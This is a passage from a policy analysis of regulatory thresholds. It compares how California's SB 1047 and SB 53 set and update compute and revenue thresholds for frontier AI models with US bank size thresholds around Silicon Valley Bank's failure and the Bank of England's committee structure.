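The bill now had a fixed threshold and nobody to update it. Two weeks later, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, led by Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, added someone to do so. The committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) notes that the threshold might have to fall if models trained with 10^25 FLOP became dangerous, or rise if those at 10^26 proved harmless and threatened to overwhelm the regulator.

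The committee saw a more serious problem with fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP would take over responsibility for it from the original developer. But OpenAI's guidance implied that about 200,000 tokens, or fragments of text, were enough to start changing a model's behaviour. Leaked figures suggested that the company had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, 65 million times as many. Below that threshold, the original developer would have had to answer for models that other people had altered substantially.

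The amended bill told a new Frontier Model Division to revise both compute figures by regulation, by January 2027 and annually after that. The committee recognised that the division would decide whom the law covered and how strictly to enforce it, so it put a five-member board in charge of the division. The governor would appoint three members, one each from the open-source community, the AI industry and academia, and each house of the legislature would appoint one.

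In August Wiener amended the bill again. He did so in response to industry advice and removed the division, according to the encyclopedia article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. The amended bill gave the power to set the figures to the Government Operations Agency, which already oversaw the state's technology department. The bill also kept the board, expanded it to nine members, and required its approval before any regulation could take effect.

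The governor would have appointed five of the board's nine members, subject to Senate confirmation: one from the open-source community, one from the AI industry, and one expert each in weapons of mass destruction, AI safety and the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. The Speaker of the Assembly would have chosen two academics, and the Senate Rules Committee two people of any background. The bill reserved no seat for workers or consumers, although it provided for both in a group that would plan a public computing cluster.

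Members could not take instructions from anyone or hold a financial interest in a company the board regulated. They could serve for up to eight years, but only "at the pleasure" of whoever had appointed them, so the governor could have dismissed a majority of the board without giving a reason. Majone's case for independent bodies depends on secure terms, which the experts on this board would not have had. The board could only approve or reject what the agency proposed. If the agency proposed nothing, the original figures would have stayed in force.

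Another, less noticed change concerned which models the regulator had to cover. The July text required it to cover models that posed "the greatest risk" of critical harm, which would have justified raising the threshold to follow the leading developers. The final text changed this to "significant risk", which called for lowering the threshold as training became more efficient. However, the cost floor would have prevented the California agency from following that direction. The EU's AI Act gives the Commission no such clear direction.

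### What the agency could not change

The agency could change the compute figure, but only the legislature could change the $100 million floor, apart from an annual adjustment for inflation. At first the two tests were nearly the same, since the law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) put the cost of training with 10^26 FLOP at about $100 million. They would have separated as computing became cheaper. A model had to pass both, so the threshold that counted was the higher one:

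effective threshold = the larger of the agency's figure and ($100 million ÷ price per FLOP)

Suppose the price of computing halves every two years, training efficiency triples every year, and inflation is zero.

| | 2024 | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of 10^26 FLOP | $100 million | $50 million | $25 million |
| Compute that $100 million buys | 10^26 | 2 × 10^26 | 4 × 10^26 |
| Compute needed to match the 2024 model | 10^26 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^24 |
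| Cost of matching the 2024 model | $100 million | $5.6 million | $0.3 million |

If the agency had cut the compute threshold to 10^25 FLOP in 2028 to catch efficient models, the change would have had no effect, because only models above 4 × 10^26 FLOP would have cost enough to be covered. If it had raised the threshold to 10^27, it would have exempted every model between 4 × 10^26 and 10^27 FLOP. In practice the agency could have narrowed the law's coverage but not widened it, and coverage would have narrowed anyway as computing prices fell.

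To keep covering models as capable as the 2024 one, the legislature would have had to lower the floor to $5.6 million in 2026 and about $300,000 in 2028, which would have brought in the startups that Wiener had promised to spare. The committee had noted that legislators might have to lower the floor if a 10^26 model became cheaper than $100 million and such models proved dangerous.

The division of labour was sensible in principle. Whether to burden small firms for the sake of public safety is a choice between interests, which Majone would leave to elected politicians, while the compute figure is more technical. But legislators expressed their choice as a sum of money, which also goes out of date. In August they added a second minimum, of $10 million, for fine-tuning, so the agency could no longer do much about the problem that had worried the committee most.

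### Objections, replies and the veto

The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill. One worry was that a regulator able to redefine "covered model" could extend the law to companies that had never expected it to cover them. The committee replied that the cost floor protected such companies, and that the regulator's discretion was "considerably constrained" because it had to follow the scientific literature and widely accepted standards. Supporters made the same case in the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, stressing that the board had to approve every regulation and that the agency couldn't change the monetary thresholds.

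The floor addressed startups' concerns well. The appeal to science and standards was weaker, because there was no accepted standard for tolerable risk from AI and a regulator could have defended quite different figures. The board was meant to compensate by including several points of view, which is a reasonable way to handle a question of values, but its members would have come almost entirely from technical backgrounds.

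In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom gave the bill's rigidity as a main reason for rejecting it. "Adaptability is critical," he wrote on 29 September, and any framework has to "keep pace with the technology itself." He objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might become just as dangerous. He also said it could give the public a false sense of security. He described the board as overseeing the development of models, but didn't mention that it would vote each year on a new compute figure.

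That omission makes the message a poor account of the bill, but Newsom had a point. No annual update could have extended the bill to a small model that cost less than $100 million to train. His preferred alternative, judging a system's actual risks whatever it cost to train, would have needed a regulator with far more discretion than SB 1047 offered. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz rejected the idea that the governor had found the bill not comprehensive enough, and thought his presidential ambitions were a likelier motive.

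### SB 53 and the power that disappeared

After the veto, Newsom convened the working group that wrote the California report on frontier AI policy. The report's final version, in June 2025, recommended transparency and outside verification, and advised lawmakers to allow for changes to both a threshold's value and the measure it uses. The Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, gave more practical advice in its comments on the draft. It wanted the law to set dates for reviewing its definitions, name the body that would update them and limit that body's options.

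Wiener's next bill at first came close to this. The July 2025 version, described in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), would have let the state's Attorney General redefine a "large developer" by regulation every year. The initial threshold was again 10^26 FLOP. Californians elect their Attorney General, so the complaint that nobody had voted for the person changing the threshold would have carried less weight than it did against the board. But the Attorney General would also have enforced the law, both choosing which companies it covered and suing those that broke it.

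The draft also handled small firms better than SB 1047 had. The Attorney General could cover only well-resourced developers at the frontier of AI. If smaller or less advanced developers turned out to pose a substantial catastrophic risk, the Attorney General had to report this promptly to the legislature with a proposal, and could cover them only under a new law. Like SB 1047, the draft left the decision about small firms to the legislature, but it added this reporting duty and defined the limit in words whose meaning would not change with the price of computing.

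By September the bill no longer included this power. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists its removal among the changes made "to address opposition concerns", along with dropping mandatory audits and raising the revenue test from $100 million to $500 million. *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the bill's weakening to lobbying by the technology industry.

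The law Newsom signed covers any developer that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 FLOP. The National Law Review explains that the most demanding duties apply only if the developer and its affiliates had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. One advantage of testing revenue instead of training cost is that revenue doesn't fall when chips get cheaper. But a startup with billions from investors and little revenue avoids the heavier duties, however powerful its model is.

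The Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after, whether to change these definitions. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* requires it to consider whether developers can tell early and easily if the law covers them, whether outsiders can check, and whether the definitions match federal ones where that fits the law's purpose. SB 1047 would have required its agency to consider how much compute had gone into models identified as likely to cause critical harm. SB 53 has no equivalent, and requires only that the definitions keep up with frontier models.

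The department mainly handles the state government's own computer systems, so it is an unusual choice for this work. The legislature doesn't have to respond to its recommendations or vote on them. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* still describes the arrangement as somewhat adaptable. The Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* leaves open whether the department can persuade legislators to change the figure as it goes out of date.

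The institute's three suggestions separate the bills fairly clearly:

| | Fixed review dates | Named updater | Limited options |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, final text | Yearly, from January 2027 | Government Operations Agency, with the board's approval | Two compute figures, with cost floors it can't change |
| SB 53, July 2025 draft | Yearly, from January 2027 | Attorney General | Only well-resourced developers at the frontier |
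| SB 53, as signed | Yearly reports, from January 2027 | None; the Department of Technology advises | No limit on what the legislature may do |

SB 1047 satisfied all three and would still have failed to keep its threshold current, because its limits on the regulator ruled out the change that better training methods would make necessary. Limiting a regulator's options is useful only if the remaining options include the corrections it is likely to need. The July draft of SB 53 had a milder form of the same weakness, but it at least required the Attorney General to tell legislators when the limits had become a problem. The signed law kept little besides the review dates.

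New York's RAISE Act closely follows California's SB 53. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups the two with a later Illinois law, all of which rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that brought it into line with SB 53, including the 10^26 FLOP and $500 million tests. The amended act also sets up an office in the state's Department of Financial Services that can make rules, which California's Department of Technology can't do under SB 53. But a general power to make rules doesn't normally let an agency change a number in the statute. Unless the legislature has expressly delegated that power, changing either test requires another act.

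### The legislature returns to the number

The state's register of required reports showed no recommendation by August 2026 (*Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*), and the first was not due until the following January. That August, after the Hugging Face hack, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The year's legislative session ended with the threshold unchanged. In November, *Trust but Verify*, from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, still listed which companies to cover as one of the open decisions in carrying out the law (Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues, 2026).

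Bauer-Kahan's committee had added the updating power to SB 1047 and later reported its removal from SB 53. On 7 December she introduced AB 1, which would lower the threshold to 10^25 FLOP. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *RTFB* that the bill would also place evaluators inside the companies and strengthen enforcement. The Speaker is a co-author and the Attorney General is a co-sponsor. The bill draws on a report that Newsom's administration published in November, but Newsom leaves office in January, so his successor will decide whether to sign it.

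A bill passed in 2027 would normally take effect in January 2028, about 27 months after Newsom signed SB 53. If training efficiency triples each year, a given capability will by then need about a twelfth of the compute it did at signing, so a tenfold cut in the threshold would roughly restore the original level of protection. Legislators can evidently reopen a threshold sooner than sceptics expect, at least after a serious incident, but they would have to do it again about two years later.

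The Senate received a more ambitious bill, Josh Becker's SB 27, on the same day. It would cap the share of computing power that companies may use for AI research and could limit how fast capabilities advance. Mowshowitz reports that the government would decide how those limits change over time. Such limits would restrain companies far more than a duty to publish a safety plan does, so who may dismiss the regulator, and on what grounds, would matter more than it did for the board that Newsom rejected.

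## The size threshold for strict bank supervision and the failure of Silicon Valley Bank

The United States had a dispute over a threshold in banking law several years before California's dispute. In 2010 Congress required stricter supervision of every bank with at least $50 billion in assets. In 2018 it raised the threshold to $250 billion and let the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, decide how strictly to supervise banks with between $100 billion and $250 billion. In March 2023 a bank in that range, Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), collapsed in two days.

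### The fifty-billion-dollar line

Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act in 2010 in response to the financial crisis, in which the government had rescued firms it considered "too big to fail". Section 165 of the act aimed to prevent or reduce the danger that a large financial firm's failure poses to the whole system. It required the Fed to apply "enhanced prudential standards" to bank holding companies, the parent companies of most American banks, with at least $50 billion in assets. These companies had to pass stress tests, which simulate a severe recession to see whether a bank has enough capital to absorb the losses. They also had to keep enough easily sold assets to survive a loss of funding, appoint a chief risk officer, and write a "living will" explaining how to close them down safely.

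Labonte and Perkins (2017), in *Bank Systemic Risk Regulation*, a report for Congress, explain that size is only a proxy for the harm a bank's failure would do, but a fixed size threshold is simple, transparent and easy to check. An official list of dangerous banks could make those banks more reckless, because investors lend too freely to a bank they expect the government to rescue. Daniel Tarullo, then a Fed governor, argued that Congress had avoided publishing such a list by setting the threshold far below the size of any bank that people thought too big to fail. The Clearing House, a bankers' association, instead traced the figure to an early Senate bill that would have let the Fed supervise only banks above $50 billion. By its account, Congress dropped that plan but kept the number.

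The low threshold also covered many ordinary lenders. One complaint at a U.S. Senate hearing was that an "arbitrary asset threshold" had put banks from Birmingham, Alabama, and Cincinnati, Ohio, under rules meant for Wall Street. Tarullo suggested raising it to $100 billion in 2014, and Barney Frank, one of the two legislators the act is named after, later suggested $125 billion with automatic increases. Senator Sherrod Brown defended the lower threshold, arguing that the failure of several mid-sized banks together could do as much damage as the failure of one large bank, according to American Banker's *What regulators want in the reg relief push*.

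Labonte and Perkins looked for a natural gap between dangerous and harmless banks and found none, so the data could not settle the argument. State Street, which handles securities for other investors, scored 148 on the regulators' index of global systemic importance at the end of 2015. Capital One, a larger bank that mainly lends to consumers, scored 20. The Fed could do little about such mismatches between size and systemic importance. It could make the rules stricter for riskier banks, and on the advice of a council of regulators it could raise the $50 billion threshold for some duties, such as living wills. Only Congress could raise it for stress tests, liquidity and risk management.

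### A range left to the Federal Reserve

The Senate passed the 2018 reform 67 to 31, with support from both parties. Banks below $100 billion left the regime almost entirely, while those above $250 billion stayed in it automatically. For banks in between, the law still required periodic Fed stress tests, but the Fed could impose the other standards only if it judged that they would help financial stability or the bank's own soundness. The Center for American Progress' *5 Questions for the Fed’s Vice Chairman for Supervision* (2018) warned that the bill would lift several post-crisis rules from 25 of the 38 largest banks.

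Economic growth explains little of this change. The US economy grew by about 37 percent in dollar terms between 2010 and 2018, so a $50 billion threshold that kept pace would have risen to about $69 billion. Congress chose a figure more than three times as high because it wanted fewer banks under strict supervision. Elected politicians made this decision about acceptable risk openly.

The Fed used its new discretion in October 2019. It divided banks with more than $100 billion into four categories, which American Banker's *Basel, G-SIB proposals lower bank capital across the board* described as still in use in March 2026. One of the main differences between them was the liquidity coverage ratio:

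liquidity coverage ratio = easily sold assets ÷ net cash outflow expected in 30 days of stress

| Category | Banks covered | Stress tests | Minimum liquidity coverage ratio | Must unrealised losses on bonds available for sale reduce capital? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | The eight US banks of global systemic importance | By the Fed and by the bank, every year | 100% | Yes |
| II | $700 billion in assets, or $75 billion in cross-border activity | By the Fed and by the bank, every year | 100% | Yes |
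| III | $250 billion in assets, or $75 billion in certain riskier activities | By the Fed every year, by the bank every two years | 85% or 100%, depending on short-term funding | Bank may opt out |
| IV | Other banks with $100 billion to $250 billion | By the Fed every two years | 70% or none, depending on short-term funding | Bank may opt out |

Four governors voted for the rule. Lael Brainard voted against it and published her reasons, warning that it weakened safeguards Congress had not asked the Fed to remove.

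### Silicon Valley Bank outgrows its supervisors

SVB served technology startups and their investors. When venture capital boomed, customers deposited far more than they borrowed, mostly in accounts above the $250,000 limit for deposit insurance. The bank put much of the money into long-term bonds, which lose value when interest rates rise.

| End of year | SVB's assets | Treatment by the Fed |
|---|---|---|
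| 2017 | $51 billion | Just above the Dodd-Frank line |
| 2018 | $57 billion | Line for closer supervision raised to $100 billion in July |
| 2019 | $71 billion | Supervised as a regional bank |
| 2020 | $116 billion | Still a regional bank, because the rules use average assets |
| 2021 | $211 billion | Category IV from June |
| 2022 | $212 billion | Enhanced standards from July |

SVB therefore passed $100 billion in 2020 but became a Category IV bank only in mid-2021. It then had another year before the enhanced standards applied, and the Fed was not due to stress test it until 2024. The liquidity coverage ratio did not yet apply when SVB failed.

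One requirement of the enhanced standards took effect in time: from July 2022, SVB had to run its own liquidity stress tests. It failed them repeatedly. Its managers arranged some extra funding, but too slowly, and switched to milder assumptions. They also removed hedges that would have protected the bank against rising interest rates. By the end of the year, the bonds that SVB planned to hold to maturity were worth about $15 billion less than its accounts showed, nearly as much as its shareholders' equity of about $16 billion.

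On 8 March 2023 SVB announced that it had sold $21 billion of bonds at a loss and needed new capital. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and managers expected them to withdraw over $100 billion more the day after. The two amounts together were about 85 percent of the bank's deposits. California's banking regulator closed SVB on 10 March. Two days later, fearing a wider panic, federal authorities guaranteed every deposit at SVB and at Signature Bank, which had about $110 billion in assets. Both banks were well below the size at which Congress, in the 2018 law, presumed a bank to be a danger to the financial system.

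### What the older rules would have changed

The Federal Reserve (2023) published a review of the failure on 28 April, after seven weeks' work by staff who had not supervised the bank. Michael Barr, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, had requested the review and had an interest in the result, since his predecessor Randal Quarles had overseen the 2019 changes, as KQED noted. But the staff also criticised the Fed's conduct during Barr's tenure, and they blamed SVB's managers and directors first.

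The staff found that raising the threshold for closer supervision from $50 billion to $100 billion had delayed tougher oversight of SVB by at least three years. Under the rules in force before 2019, the bank would have faced stress tests sooner and been subject to the full liquidity coverage ratio. It would have been about 9 percent short of the liquid assets that ratio required in December 2022 and about 17 percent short in February 2023. It would also have had to count losses on some of its bonds, reducing its reported capital by $1.9 billion.

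The review was at least as hard on the supervisors. SVB had 31 unresolved supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks. Yet supervisors rated its liquidity "strong" in 2021 and did not downgrade any of its ratings until August 2022. When SVB failed its own liquidity tests, they treated the shortfall as an operational matter, although the shortfall broke a Fed regulation. They spent more than seven months preparing a formal agreement to fix the bank's problems, and SVB collapsed before they delivered it. Staff told the reviewers that under Quarles they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and collect more evidence before acting. No written policy had required this. In *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank*, bankregblog called such conclusions the review's most interesting but also "the most nebulous".

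Defenders of the 2018 law explain the failure differently. American Action Forum's *A mea culpa from the Fed on the failure of Silicon Valley* accepts the criticism of managers and supervisors but names inflation and the Fed's own interest rate increases, rather than the law, as the third cause. The Congressional Research Service (2023) noted that the enhanced standards cover a fairly narrow set of issues. The Fed's staff conceded that stricter requirements "may not have prevented the firm's failure" (quoted in regreport.info's *Bank’s board, EGRRCPA, supervision lapses played key roles in failure of SVB*, 2023), though they thought SVB would have been more resilient.

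The defenders have the stronger case on the individual requirements. The liquidity ratio assumes that companies withdraw at most 40 percent of their uninsured deposits in a month, so a bank that met it could not have paid out 85 percent in two days. The older capital rule would have exposed $1.9 billion of losses but not the $15 billion on bonds that SVB planned to hold to maturity. An earlier stress test would probably also have missed the problem, because the Fed's severe scenario for 2022 had long-term interest rates falling.

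Before 2019 the full ratio applied to banks with $250 billion in assets or $10 billion in foreign exposure. SVB never reached $250 billion, so the 9 percent figure depends on the foreign exposure test, which regulators, not Congress, wrote and later removed. The Federal Reserve review adds in a footnote that SVB might have kept its foreign business below the limit if the test had still applied.

The delay in assigning a specialist team is harder to excuse. Under the older supervision threshold, the team would have examined SVB while it was still a $60 billion bank, before it bought most of the bonds that ruined it. Instead, scheduled supervision hours fell by more than 40 percent between 2017 and 2020. Earlier scrutiny might not have saved the bank, since the specialist team acted slowly once it took over. But the delay is a more plausible way for the threshold to have mattered than any of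 the missing ratios. Averaging and transition periods, which suit a bank that grows by 5 percent a year, lengthened the delay because SVB tripled in size in two years.

Congress and the Fed share responsibility for this. Congress removed the automatic requirements but let the Fed apply them to banks with at least $100 billion in assets, a size that SVB reached in 2020. In its 2019 rule, the Fed chose milder standards and long transition periods for banks of that size. Fed officials could say they were doing what Congress intended, and legislators could say they had left the Fed free to act.

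### Naming dangerous firms one by one

Congress could have avoided a size threshold by having regulators name each dangerous bank. A 2017 House bill would have done this for all but the largest global banks, while requiring the Fed to evaluate banks "within the limits of its existing resources". Dodd-Frank already used this method for financial companies that are not banks. The Financial Stability Oversight Council, a committee of regulators chaired by the Treasury Secretary, can place such a company under the Fed's supervision if two-thirds of its voting members agree, including the Secretary. The elected government therefore has a veto.

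In December 2014 the council voted nine to one to designate MetLife, an insurer with about $900 billion in assets. MetLife sued, and in March 2016 a federal judge, Rosemary Collyer, cancelled the designation. She found that the council had broken its own published guidance by not assessing how likely MetLife was to get into difficulty. She also found that it had assumed MetLife's failure would cause large losses at other firms without estimating them, and had refused to consider what designation would cost the company. The government appealed but dropped the case in January 2018, under President Trump.

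The council had designated only four companies. It released GE Capital in 2016, AIG in 2017 and Prudential in 2018, which left none.

Designating firms individually makes regulators more accountable than a fixed threshold does. MetLife received reasons for its designation, disputed them before an independent judge and won, whereas a bank with $51 billion in assets in 2017 could only lobby Congress. But regulators have to justify a designation before anything has gone wrong, and as Labonte and Perkins point out, nobody can prove that a firm is systemically important until it is in distress. The EU relies on a similar procedure to catch dangerous AI models below its compute threshold. A developer could raise the same objections as MetLife, and the Commission would need evidence about a model that may not yet have harmed anyone.

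### Raising the thresholds by formula

When regulators adopted the 2019 categories, they promised to review the dollar figures periodically, but they have not changed any of them since. In July 2023 Barr instead proposed extending more of the capital rules to every bank above $100 billion, but regulators never adopted the plan. He gave up the supervision post in February 2025 to avoid a legal fight over whether Trump could remove him, and Trump gave the post to Michelle Bowman, another Fed governor.

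Bowman wants to raise the thresholds. In January 2026 she suggested tying them to nominal GDP, the size of the economy in current dollars, according to Banking Dive. As Bowman (2026) told Congress in June, banks that simply grow with the economy otherwise end up under rules designed for larger and more complex ones. The formula is simple:

new threshold = old threshold × (nominal GDP now ÷ nominal GDP when the threshold was set)

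Risk.net calculated in *Bowman’s GDP-linked proposal would lift bank thresholds by 42%* that the proposal would raise the thresholds by 41.8 percent, enough to move five banks out of Category III. In September Reuters reported that the Fed was drafting a plan with somewhat rounder figures. The Chinese newspaper 证券时报 relayed the details in *美联储，酝酿大动作* (2026), including which thresholds the Fed cannot change.

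| Current threshold | Who can change it | Raised by 41.8% | Reported plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion, for stress tests by the Fed | Congress | $142 billion | No change without Congress |
| $100 billion, for extra capital planning, liquidity and reporting rules | Regulators | $142 billion | About $150 billion |
| $250 billion, for automatic enhanced standards | Congress | $355 billion | No change without Congress |
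| $700 billion, for Category II | Regulators | $993 billion | About $1 trillion |

U.S. Bancorp, Capital One, PNC and Truist could grow more before reaching the top threshold. Critics quoted in the same report expect more mergers, less competition and greater risk to the system. *Fed's Bowman unveils major overhaul of its bank supervision* (Berry, 2026) reports that Bowman also announced an overhaul of supervision in October, and that the Fed plans to let banks grow larger before tougher standards apply.

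In February, thirteen Republican senators had urged regulators to make a single catch-up increase followed by automatic ones, because regulators tend not to act when each increase requires a new rulemaking (Scott, Crapo, Rounds and colleagues, 2026, *Letter to Prudential Regulators on Indexing*). They called indexing "fundamentally a mechanical process". A House committee has approved a bill, H.R. 6553, that would put indexing into law.

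The calculation is mechanical once an index is chosen, but choosing the index takes judgment. Consumer prices rose by roughly 27 percent over the period in which GDP rose by 42 percent, so an inflation index would put the lowest threshold near $127 billion instead of $142 billion. Bureaucracy Times' *Federal Register Watch* (2026) reports that the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures bank deposits, has proposed an inflation index for one of its own rules. An index based on GDP assumes that the danger a bank poses depends on its share of the economy, which is reasonable for systemic risk. The senators' letter doesn't mention SVB or the possibility that the 2019 figures were too high to begin with, in which case indexing would preserve the mistake.

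It also works best for quantities that change slowly. According to the senators, GDP had grown 49 percent since 2019. The compute used to train frontier AI models grows fivefold a year, so it grows that much in three months. Bowman told Congress on 1 December that the Fed was developing a way to adjust thresholds every five years in the rules it makes alone. That schedule would be useless for a compute threshold. EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* gives no date for the Fed's proposal to make these adjustments. Many of the thresholds for large banks are in rules that the Fed shares with two other agencies, which would have to agree to any change.

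A higher threshold would have made little difference to SVB, which grew so fast that its average assets would have passed $150 billion only months after they passed $100 billion. It would matter more for a bank the size of Signature that stays between the two figures. The capital rules regulators proposed in March 2026 may close one of the gaps SVB exposed anyway, because they would make more large banks count unrealised bond losses. Bowman has said that an outside analysis of the failure is under way, according to American Banker's *Bowman says capital changes will fuel small-business lending*. The Fed may propose its new thresholds before the public sees the results.

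## The Bank of England's committees

After Silicon Valley Bank failed, Congress and the Federal Reserve could each blame the other, because neither had said how much risk the rules for mid-sized banks should allow. In 1997 the United Kingdom divided responsibility for interest rates more clearly. An elected minister sets the goal as a number, and a committee of experts at the Bank of England, the country's central bank, chooses how to reach it. The economists Guy Debelle and Stanley Fischer had named two kinds of central bank independence in 1994. A bank with goal independence chooses its own target, while one with instrument independence, like the Bank of England, chooses only the means. Another Bank of England committee, which limits risky mortgage lending, has a much vaguer goal, and its position is closer to that of a regulator setting an AI threshold.

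### The Chancellor's target and the committee's rate

Before 1997 the Chancellor of the Exchequer, the UK's finance minister, set interest rates with advice from the Bank's Governor, so any Chancellor could cut rates before an election. Gordon Brown gave up this power within days of taking office so that nobody would suspect party politics was behind a rate decision (House of Lords Economic Affairs Committee, *Making an independent Bank of England work better*, 2023). Parliament put the change into law in 1998.

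The Chancellor must set the inflation target at least once a year, in a published letter called the remit. Brown began with 2.5 percent and in 2003 changed it to 2 percent on a different price index, where it has stayed. John Healey confirmed the target again in October 2026, according to Financial News' *Healey confirms 2% inflation target for MPC with CPI at 3.1%* (2026). The Monetary Policy Committee then votes eight times a year on Bank Rate, which influences what banks charge borrowers and pay savers. In November it raised the rate to 4 percent.

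If inflation is more than one percentage point above or below the target, the Governor has to write an open letter to the Chancellor. According to HM Treasury's *HMT open letters*, the letter must cover, among other things, the reasons for the miss, the committee's response, how long the return to target should take, and the trade-off the committee has made between inflation and output. The Governor writes again after three months if inflation is still outside the range. The economist Charlie Bean estimated in 1998 that inflation might be outside the range 40 to 60 percent of the time, but the first letter came only after ten years, according to Financial News' *Bank of England tells MPs annual remit setting is atypical* (2026). Letters have been common since 2021. No Governor has lost the job over a missed target, so the procedure enforces explanation more than results.

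The committee has nine members. The monarch appoints the Governor and three deputy governors on the advice of the Prime Minister and Chancellor, the Chancellor appoints four outside experts, and the Bank's board appoints the chief economist. The Governor serves a single eight-year term, the deputies serve renewable five-year terms, and the outside experts serve renewable three-year terms. The Bank can dismiss an outside expert only with the Chancellor's consent, and only for long absence, bankruptcy, or being unable or unfit to do the job. It cannot dismiss one over an unwelcome vote, whereas whoever appointed a member of California's proposed board could have dismissed that member at any time, for any reason.

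The Monetary Policy Committee publishes minutes, each member's vote and a quarterly report with forecasts. Members of Parliament on the House of Commons Treasury Committee question the policy committee's members and hold a hearing on each new appointment, but can't veto one. The government can overrule a rate decision in "extreme economic circumstances", but its order lapses unless both Houses of Parliament approve it within 28 days. No government has used this power.

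Parliament has less control over the goal, because the Chancellor can change the target by letter without a vote. The Bank told MPs in December 2026 that setting a remit every year is unusual and that many other countries review theirs perhaps every five years. Ministers have not changed the numerical target since 2003, but they have often changed the text around it. In 2013, for example, George Osborne told the committee to explain how it weighed a faster return to target against the damage to output. Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor, told the Lords committee that such changes had accumulated with hardly any public discussion.

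### Does independence lower inflation?

Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers published the best-known evidence in 1993. They scored the central banks of 16 rich countries for independence, combining two earlier indices based on matters such as who appointed the governor and whether the government could overrule the bank. They then compared the scores with each country's economic record from 1955 to 1988. These are eight of the sixteen:

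| Country | Independence (higher = more independent) | Average yearly inflation |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | 4 | 3.0% |
| Switzerland | 4 | 3.2% |
| United States | 3.5 | 4.1% |
| Japan | 2.5 | 4.9% |
| United Kingdom | 2 | 6.7% |
| Italy | 1.75 | 7.3% |
| Spain | 1.5 | 8.5% |
| New Zealand | 1 | 7.6% |

Countries with more independent central banks had lower and steadier inflation. Their growth and unemployment were no worse, so independence appeared to cost nothing.

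A correlation across 16 countries can't show what caused what. Adam Posen, who later sat on the Monetary Policy Committee, argued in the 1990s that a financial industry hostile to inflation produces both an independent central bank and low inflation. Germans who remembered the hyperinflation of 1923 might have kept prices stable under any law. In 1997 Marta Campillo and Jeffrey Miron compared more countries, accounted for other differences such as openness to trade and past inflation, and found that independence explained very little. Jeroen Klomp and Jakob de Haan combined 59 studies in 2010 and found that journals had favoured positive results, but an effect remained after correcting for this. Independence probably reduces inflation, but by less than the 1993 comparison suggests.

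The British record is similarly ambiguous. Inflation has averaged 2.5 percent since independence, compared with 7.3 percent from 1967 to 1997, according to the Treasury Committee's *Is the framework for Bank of England independence still fit for purpose* (2026). But it had already settled near 2.5 percent when Brown acted, and inflation fell across the industrialised world as cheap imports spread. Bond prices give a cleaner test because they moved immediately. Mark Spiegel of the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco found that the long-term inflation implied by British government bonds dropped by roughly half a percentage point after the announcement. Investors evidently found the promise of low inflation more credible than before, as Majone expected from delegation.

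The experts then missed their inflation target badly. Inflation rose from 0.7 percent at the start of 2021 to 11.1 percent in October 2022, a 41-year high. The pandemic and Russia's invasion of Ukraine caused much of the increase, but the Bank had forecast that the rise would be temporary and had raised rates only twice before the invasion. In an August 2023 survey, people dissatisfied with the Bank's handling of interest rates outnumbered those satisfied by 21 percentage points, the worst result since the survey began in 1999.

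This episode is weak evidence against independence, because most rich countries had similar inflation and similarly independent central banks. In Turkey, where the president had dismissed three central bank governors in two years and pressed for lower rates, inflation was about 85 percent. But the episode does weaken the claim that a committee of specialists will foresee problems. The Lords committee blamed part of the error on central bankers who used similar models and didn't challenge one another enough. Three of the four deputy governors had also worked at the Treasury. An expert board for AI could have the same weakness if most of its members came from a few laboratories and universities.

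### A democratic deficit

The Lords committee concluded in November 2023 that Parliament should keep the Bank's independence, but that a "democratic deficit" had emerged because Parliament hadn't increased its scrutiny as the Bank acquired more duties. The committee wanted the Chancellor to publish remit letters in draft and present the final versions to both Houses. It also recommended a shorter remit, an independent review of appointments and a parliamentary review of the Bank every five years. The Bank has its own evaluation office, but the office draws its staff from the Bank and takes its assignments from the Bank's board.

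The Bank responded mainly by improving its forecasting. It had already hired Ben Bernanke, a former Federal Reserve chair, to review its methods. It accepted all 12 of his recommendations and published its first evaluation of its own forecasts in January 2026. Progress on parliamentary control has been slower. In October 2026 the Chancellor sent three parliamentary committee chairs a copy of a remit letter he had already signed. The previous month, the Treasury Committee had opened an inquiry into monetary independence on its own initiative, and the Bank argued in its evidence for keeping the essentials of the existing arrangements. Parliament could hold a regular review without the Bank's agreement, so it is partly responsible for the deficit.

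### Parliament approves the tool and experts choose the number

The Financial Policy Committee deals with risks to the whole financial system. Parliament established it in law after the 2008 crisis. It normally has 13 members: six Bank officials, five outsiders, the head of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), and a Treasury official who can't vote. It explains its view of the risks in a report twice a year.

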